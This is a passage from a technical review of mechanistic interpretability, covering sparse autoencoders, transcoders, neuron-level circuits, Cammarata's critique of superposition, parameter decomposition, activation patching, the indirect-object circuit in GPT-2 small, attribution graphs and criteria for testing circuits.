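$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two terms.

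The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate feature strengths. If $x$ consists of a single feature with strength 1, training minimises $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.9. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

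An SAE describes what is in a layer's activations at one point, and leaves out how the layer computed them. A transcoder is meant to fill that in. It reads the input $h$ of an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{minimise } \|\text{MLP}(h) - W_{\text{dec}} f - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes to it along another. Leaving aside attention and layer normalisation, the direct influence of an early feature on a later one is therefore a single number, the dot product of the early feature's writing direction and the later feature's reading direction. With an SAE, we would have to follow the signal through all the original neurons in between. But the transcoder's training objective compares only outputs, so a transcoder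 could match the original layer's outputs well and still compute them differently.

In 2023, another Anthropic team popularized SAEs by decomposing the activations of the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Some of these features responded specifically to DNA sequences, legal text or Hebrew script. The neurons were much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

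### What a dictionary costs

The 2023 dictionary has about eight features to label for every neuron. Even without the labels, it is about 32 times the size of the layer it describes. With 4,096 features, its encoder and decoder contain about 4.2 million parameters. The MLP layer reads from and writes to a stream 128 wide, so its two weight matrices contain only about 131,000. To explain a single text, a reader needs only the few features active on it, but a complete account of the layer has to cover all 4,096.

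The dictionary also leaves an error, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. When researchers trace a behaviour through SAE features, they often keep this error as an extra, unlabelled part of the model, because the behaviour may depend on it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list the error among their reasons for going back to neurons.

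Features also don't always match the pattern they seem to track. Suppose one feature fires on words that begin with "s", and another fires on the word "short". Since "short" always begins with "s", the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by including the "s" information in the "short" feature and not activating the "s" feature on that word. The "s" feature then has an exception that its label omits. Researchers call this problem absorption. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the opposite failure, in which a feature that supposedly meant "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

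More fundamentally, there is no single dictionary to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The resulting SAEs shared only 30% of their features. The older design, which penalizes activation strength, was more stable across seeds than the newer one, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, but the problem appeared in several layers of three models.

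On a charitable reading, each seed finds a different sample of real features because the model has far more of them than the dictionary can hold. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But they also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE, and many of those features split into several others. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore add new features and also combine old ones. If the features change with the size of the dictionary, it is hard to see how anyone could compile a complete list of them.

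In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their SAE features got automatic description scores similar to those of features from trained models. This is likely because text is full of patterns. Even a random network gives the same token similar activations each time, so a feature can fire on one word and earn a good label. A high score for a feature or neuron label can therefore show that the label fits the text without showing that the model learned anything. More interpretability methods should probably be tested with this control.

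In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that extracts features with sparse coding and uses separate metrics, based on behavioural tasks, to check whether those features match human concepts.

### Choosing a dictionary size by counting bits

Reconstruction error and sparsity can't settle how large a dictionary should be, because making it larger tends to improve both. Taken far enough, this leads to a dictionary with an entry for every text. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid that by choosing the size with the shortest description length. They compare dictionaries of different sizes that reconstruct the activations equally well. If a token needs $k$ active features from a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes 7 bits, the cost is roughly

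$$k\,(7 + \log_2 D)$$

Doubling the size of the dictionary adds one bit to the identification of each active feature. In the GPT-2 example, with 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000, doubling would lengthen the description of each active feature from 21.6 bits to 22.6, so the larger dictionary shortens the total description only if the number of active features falls to 62 or fewer.

That leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Another 25,000 directions, each with 768 numbers at 7 bits per number, take about 134 million bits. If doubling the dictionary cut the active features from 65 to 60, it would save 48 bits per token, and the savings would offset those extra bits after about 2.8 million tokens.

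On images of handwritten digits, the method selected a medium-sized dictionary, which gave the shortest description. Its features represented line segments that many digits share. Very large dictionaries memorised whole digits from the dataset, and very small ones broke digits into fragments.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that readers can understand each feature separately and add up the results. Otherwise, a short code might be as unreadable as a compressed file. Even with this requirement, description length determines the size of the dictionary but not which features it contains. Two SAEs trained from different seeds can have the same description length and still differ in most of their features.

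### A fairer comparison with neurons

These drawbacks make it important to check carefully whether SAEs beat plain neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the usual comparison was unfair to neurons in two ways.

The researchers used subject-verb agreement, a standard test in which a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. A good circuit is faithful, meaning it reproduces the full model's preference on its own. It is also complete, meaning the preference disappears when they ablate only the circuit. They then measured how many units a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B needed to be both faithful and complete.

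Arora and colleagues first changed where they measured neurons. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, but by that point the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, before $W_2$. In Llama, each neuron adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the output, nearly all of them nonzero, so a behaviour that depends on ten neurons will appear to depend on thousands of output coordinates. Measuring before $W_2$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately but not on individual output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons, which would explain the smaller circuits.

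That left a smaller gap, which they closed by changing how they estimated each unit's effect. The earlier method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of the model's output as a unit moves from its value on one input to its value on another. It needs several passes through the model (they used ten) and can be noisy. Their replacement, RelP, takes the slope in a single pass, treating each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for the given input.

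SiLU, the function inside Llama's neurons, illustrates the difference. It multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. An input of 2 gives $2 \times 0.881 = 1.76$. The exact slope at that point is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope credits it with 2.18, more than the function produced. RelP holds the 0.881 fixed and credits the input with 1.76. Where a neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each half the credit so that the total doesn't double. These simplifications affect only the ranking, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

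With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons had close to ideal faithfulness and completeness, and roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Llama has 458,752 neurons in total, and a neuron at two different tokens counts as two in these circuit sizes. SAE features did about as well for circuits of the same size, but they needed extra training and left an error term. The result also held without matched pairs of sentences, and Arora and colleagues report further support from two Gemma models.

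Subject-verb agreement is one of a language model's simplest tasks, so the result shows that SAEs have no advantage on an easy task. It is also weak evidence about whether the neurons have clear meanings, since a circuit can be small and still unreadable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

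Still, anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary should now show that it beats the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits mostly left out this comparison.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026 that he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped collect.

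His alternative is recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a reason for each step, even though the finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture on its own.

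The two explanations make different predictions about smaller networks. Under superposition, each neuron should represent more unrelated things, while under recursive generalisation it should represent a broader category. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern. A small model has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is his best evidence because it tests the two explanations against each other and doesn't depend on finding a clever name for one strange neuron.

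He also reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. If superposition had made the neurons hard to interpret, it is not obvious why these changes would help, because the network still has as many concepts to represent and as many neurons to represent them.

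Cammarata also revisits the original evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with that structure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* doesn't quite contradict him, because its probes show what a researcher can recover, not what the network uses.

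For language models the evidence is thinner. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job or two, and on how many weak activations are included.

That flexibility is a problem for the thesis. If a chain of related steps can join "iy" to "do it yourself", an analyst could probably join many pairs of unrelated things. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a case in which the link looks real. A neuron in a frontier model fired on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. He could therefore check the link independently, which is much better than relying on its plausibility.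 Even the description of the famous cat-and-car neuron needed some adjustment. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Most researchers who replied accept that the work is interesting but dispute how much follows from it. thezvi points out that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also objects, in the Hindustan Times, that a correct label may leave out what a neuron does in combination with others. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with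 one for socks.

Other critics are harsher. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. A researcher can name the main function of most neurons and still account for very little of what the network computes, because the names are much less precise than the activations.

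Llama has 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Even if each neuron has one clean meaning, those meanings must overlap in the stream, much as the toy model's features do. Cammarata's evidence about whether neurons are good units therefore doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons and SAE features are both ways to divide up activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (January 2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's parameters as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for a set of components, each of the same length, that add up to it:

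$$\theta^* \approx \sum_c P_c$$

The method trains the components towards three aims: their sum should match the network's parameters, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple.

The second aim takes the most work. For each input, APD estimates how much each component matters by asking how far the output would move if the parameters shifted in that component's direction. For a model with a single output $f$, this is

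$$A_c(x) = \big|\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot P_c\big|$$

It then keeps only the components with the highest values, runs the network with those alone, and penalises any change in the output. To keep each component simple, it also penalises the rank of the component's matrices. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, while higher-rank matrices use more directions for both.

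The pentagon from the toy model shows why this can succeed where neurons fail. Its matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. The five directions overlap because they share only two dimensions, but each of the ten weights belongs to only one feature. $W$ is therefore the sum of five rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the rest to zero, and an input with a single feature needs only one of them. APD recovered components of this kind without being given the split in advance. It also separated 100 simple functions that a network computed with 50 neurons, and it found mechanisms spread over two layers, which a dictionary trained on a single layer could capture only in pieces.

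All of these were toy models whose answers the researchers already knew, which is the right place to start but doesn't show that the method works on anything larger. APD also took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, including the number of components to keep for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces and trained a small network to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply a piece with importance 0 by a random number between 0 and 1, while a piece with importance 1 stays at full strength. If the output stays roughly the same, the pieces labelled unimportant were unimportant, at least for the combinations tried. This worked on slightly larger models, and Bushnaq and colleagues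 extended the approach to a language model in 2026.

In principle, parameter components remove the error term because they have to add up to the network itself. Researchers still have to decide how strongly to reward simplicity compared with using few components, and a different balance may give a different decomposition. It also matters a great deal whether runs with different seeds would agree more on a large model than they do for SAEs, since the lack of such agreement is the most conspicuous weakness of SAE dictionaries.

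The method could also test Cammarata's thesis. A rank-one piece of an MLP layer's first matrix reads one direction from the residual stream and passes the result to one or more neurons. The training objective does not reward pieces for feeding only one neuron. If neurons are the network's real units, most pieces should still feed a single neuron each, whereas if concepts are spread across neurons, most pieces should feed many.

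## Tracing a circuit for one behaviour

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find out which neurons, learned features or weight components the model uses for it, and how those parts pass information to one another. They usually study one narrow behaviour at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle of splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, testing the guess on the model, and revising it if the test fails.

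### Choosing the prompts and the measure

The best-known example is completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts this word.

They made two choices before looking inside the model, one of which was the prompts. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, all one token long. For each sentence they also made a counterpart with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The two sentences differ only in their names, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the names. The finished circuit describes what the model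 does only on sentences built this way, not on sentences with longer names or looser grammar.

They also chose an output measure, the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

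The logit difference leaves out every other word the model might prefer. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The most likely reason for the gap is that the right name had to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary in that test, though the prompts may differ too. A circuit found with the logit difference can explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but it may not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

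### Patching activations

Activation patching tests whether a part carries information that the behaviour needs. Researchers run the model on the original sentence $x$ and on its counterpart $x'$, and save the activations from both runs. They then run it on $x$ again, replace one part's activation $v(x)$ with $v(x')$, and let the model recompute everything that comes after. If $m$ is the output measure, the part's effect is

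$$\Delta_v = m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big) - m(x)$$

A large drop means that the part carried information that differs between the sentences and that the model used this information. The test does not change what the sentences share, so it cannot find the parts that supply that shared information.

The direction of patching also matters. Suppose either of two heads could produce the right answer alone. Patching the counterpart's activation into one head changes little, because the other still works, but patching one head's original activation into a run on the counterpart could restore the whole answer. The first patch tests whether a part is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. A researcher who runs only one test may misjudge redundant parts.

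Each patch needs its own run of the model. That is manageable for 144 attention heads, but GPT-2 small also has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each one at every token of a 15-token sentence would take more than 550,000 runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the output measure at the original activation:

$$\hat{\Delta}_v = \big(v(x') - v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

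One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all the parts at once. These slopes and the activations from the two forward runs are enough to rank every neuron.

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two activations. Suppose $m = 3\,\text{ReLU}(v - 1)$, and $v$ is 2 on the original sentence and 0.5 on its counterpart. Real patching lowers $m$ from 3 to 0, an effect of $-3$. The slope at $v = 2$ is 3, so attribution patching estimates $-1.5 \times 3 = -4.5$, because it extends a straight line past the point where the function becomes flat. The error is larger in the other direction. The slope at $v = 0.5$ is 0, so the estimated effect of restoring the original activation is 0, but the real effect is $+3$. A researcher can check the top-ranked parts with real patching afterwards, but that check will miss any part wrongly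 ranked at the bottom.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by using the average slope instead. From 0.5 to 2, the slope is 0 for a third of the way and 3 for the rest, which averages 2. The estimate is then $-1.5 \times 2 = -3$, which is exactly right. Arora and colleagues sampled the slope at only ten points, which here would give an average of 2.1 and an estimate of $-3.15$.

These methods find parts that matter, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find those connections. It replaces what one head sends to a chosen receiver and freezes all the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The researchers record what the receiver computes from its changed input, then run the model again with only the receiver altered and measure the effect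 on the output.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (automated circuit discovery) in 2023 to automate the search. It starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from the counterpart sentence and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a preset threshold. The threshold largely determines the size of the circuit. The order of testing can also affect the result, since each deletion remains in place during all later tests. An alternative that takes less compute scores every connection with attribution patching or integrated gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

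### Induction heads

None of these searches shows what a part does. The simplest circuit whose parts researchers clearly understand is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Sally" as the next word.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At "Sally", it attends to the token before and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Aunt". The later head is the induction head. At the second "Aunt", its query matches the position whose preceding token was "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and copies that word towards the output. The two heads have to be in different layers, because the "Sally" position holds no information about the preceding token until the previous-token head has written it there.

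Ordinary text is a poor test of this account because a model might have learned the phrase "Aunt Sally" in training. Wang and colleagues therefore used 100 random tokens followed by the same 100. Knowledge of English doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that attends to the right place on the second pass must be using the repetition. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small (numbered by layer, then head) were among the five that attended there most strongly, and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct next token.

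### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit for the Mary and John sentence reuses both kinds of head. Wang and colleagues propose that it carries out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
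| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

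Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head directly to the final scores, they identified three heads, the **name movers**, whose loss sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the matrices that determine a head's output, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. For each name mover, the original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The copying is therefore general, but it doesn't explain why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

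A head's query determines where it attends, so Wang and colleagues next searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John). Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", and could be passing on either the name itself or the position where it first occurred.

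To separate these, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original run, where the logit difference was 3.55. Outputs from a sentence with random names in the same positions lowered it to 2.45. Outputs from a sentence in which Mary and the first John had swapped places lowered it to $-0.99$, so the model now preferred "John". Both signals matter, but position matters more. A simple sum describes all six combinations they tried:

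$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and $-1$ for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and $-1$ for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives $-3.30$, and the measured value was $-3.16$. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. This one step therefore has a short description, because two numbers are enough to predict the effect of tampering with four heads.

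The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" directly, so they must get the position signal from elsewhere. Path patching into their values led back to heads at the second "John". The **duplicate-token heads** attend from there to the first "John". The **induction heads** attend to "went", where the **previous-token heads** have stored the information that the word before was "John". If the induction heads played the same role as in the Aunt Sally example, they would make the model predict "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A label based only on repeated random tokens would have missed this use. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is computed.

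The **negative name movers** also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, which would limit the penalty during training when the prediction is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the **backup name movers** by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They kept the eight with effects above 2% that weren't already in another class, a selection they call arbitrary. The figure of 26 heads therefore depends partly on the cutoff. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, while the others include a head that attends mostly to the first "John".

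The circuit also depends on the MLP layers, which it leaves out. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but ablating all of them reverses the preference, with a logit difference of $-1.1$. The 26 heads account for how information about names moves through the sentence, but not for what the MLP layers do to it on the way.

The choice of average values for ablated heads had a similar effect. Every ordinary sentence in the dataset repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have kept information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over the three-name counterparts, separately for each template. This removes the repetition but preserves the grammar, so the circuit also doesn't explain how the model processes the grammar.

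If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", as the proposed algorithm implies, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead, as a control, left the rate at 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition is the cue. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a case that never arises in the original templates, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model handled it. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

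### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large parts that do different jobs in different texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing much smaller parts, the features of a transcoder. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

The method starts by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for all the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, the transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

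$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

With ordinary transcoders, carrying a concept through several layers often takes a chain of near-identical features, which a single cross-layer feature can replace. On one prompt about capitals, this replacement cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may use the chain, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes the model.

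For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, produced the same top word as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features do what the MLP layers did.

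Freezing has a practical purpose. It removes every nonlinear step between features, which makes the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of all the direct paths from its output to the input of $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming connections. If a "Texas" feature received 3.0 from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from "state" features and $-0.4$ from an error node, its total input would be exactly 3.1.

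Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues tried the Aunt Sally text on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graph showed "Sally" features feeding the prediction "Sally", but it didn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. A graph for the Mary and John sentence would presumably have the same gap. It could show "Mary" reaching the output, but it would miss the contribution of the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend.

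Error nodes leave a different gap in the trace, because they have no incoming connections and researchers cannot label them. When the researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malware and gave it to Haiku, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see the features behind Haiku's refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the next step is to prune it. The method rescales the connections into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If a feature supplies 0.5 of a node's input, and that node supplies 0.4 of the output's input, the feature's influence through that path is 0.2. The method then keeps the most influential nodes, with a threshold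 setting how many. Completeness is a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph traces to features it still contains. For one prompt about an acronym, the size of the graph depended on the threshold as follows.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 236, nearly nine times as many, raises completeness by half. The first few nodes each add more completeness than the later ones, much as "add s" covers many words in the plurals example while each exception covers few.

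Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so a person sorts the nodes into groups. In another acronym prompt, three features fired on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context. The researchers combined them because only the first letter, D, mattered for that prompt. For another prompt, the same features might belong in different groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could produce all the groups they needed. The need for grouping also shows how specific the features are. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, so "say 'during'" is a category that people put on the diagram rather than a single part of the replacement model.

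Building a graph from one prompt also affects which features the researcher finds. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is any number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that certain neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year, whatever that year is, and lower the scores of earlier ones. Goodfire took the 16 strongest features for each of the ten most likely answers, then hand-picked the ones with clear or interesting meanings.

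One of the strongest features raised the scores of years after about 12. But when Goodfire tried other starting years, the set of years it raised did not shift to match, so it could raise the score of 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. On the 1711 prompt, both features look like parts of a general greater-than rule, and Goodfire needed the hundred or so extra prompts to see that neither is a general rule by itself.

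### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both. In its simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two routes meet at "say Austin". There is also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

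The researchers tested the two-step route by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength. Suppressing "Texas" is the first step they could check indirectly: when they suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still said Dallas.

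The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other features because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, their method of intervening guarantees some of the feature-to-feature effects in advance. They also chose how strongly to intervene, and some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

In 2026 Arora and colleagues looked for the same circuit in the plain MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model 50 questions of this type and measured the total score of its five most likely next tokens. Unlike a logit difference, this measure counts neurons that raise all the likely answers together as well as neurons that favour the right one. For the Dallas question, they kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total, except for 12 they excluded by hand. From the remaining 257, they selected 23 with especially meaningful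 labels.

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that call for a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The six groups match the ones Anthropic found with a different model and a different kind of part, which makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artefact of the transcoder. The match is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be, because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to expect and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, partly for the clarity of their labels. Someone who hadn't seen Anthropic's diagram might not have put a neuron for Houston under "Dallas", or one for words ending in "un" under "say Austin".

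The interventions provide stronger evidence. Changing the strength of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing "Texas" led the model to name the capital of another state. Intervening on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state itself in most of the 50 questions. That neuron evidently has a similar role across the whole set, which a graph of one prompt could not have shown.

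The diagram with six groups takes a few seconds to read. Describing all 257 neurons for this one question about Dallas would take about 7,700 words at 30 words per label, without covering the connections among them.

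## Testing a circuit

A circuit diagram implies that a reader can ignore the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues defined three scores to test that claim for their 26-head circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the same three as the usual criteria, though papers calculate them in different ways.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

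Let $M$ be the set of all the heads in the model and $C$ the set of heads in the circuit. For any set of heads $X$, let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only those heads run normally and researchers have ablated all the others. A circuit is faithful if it does about as well alone as the full model does:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \ \text{ is small}$$

It is complete if the two still match after researchers remove the same heads $K$ from both:

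$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

It is minimal if every head $v$ makes a clear difference, at least when some set $K$ of other heads is already gone:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \ \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

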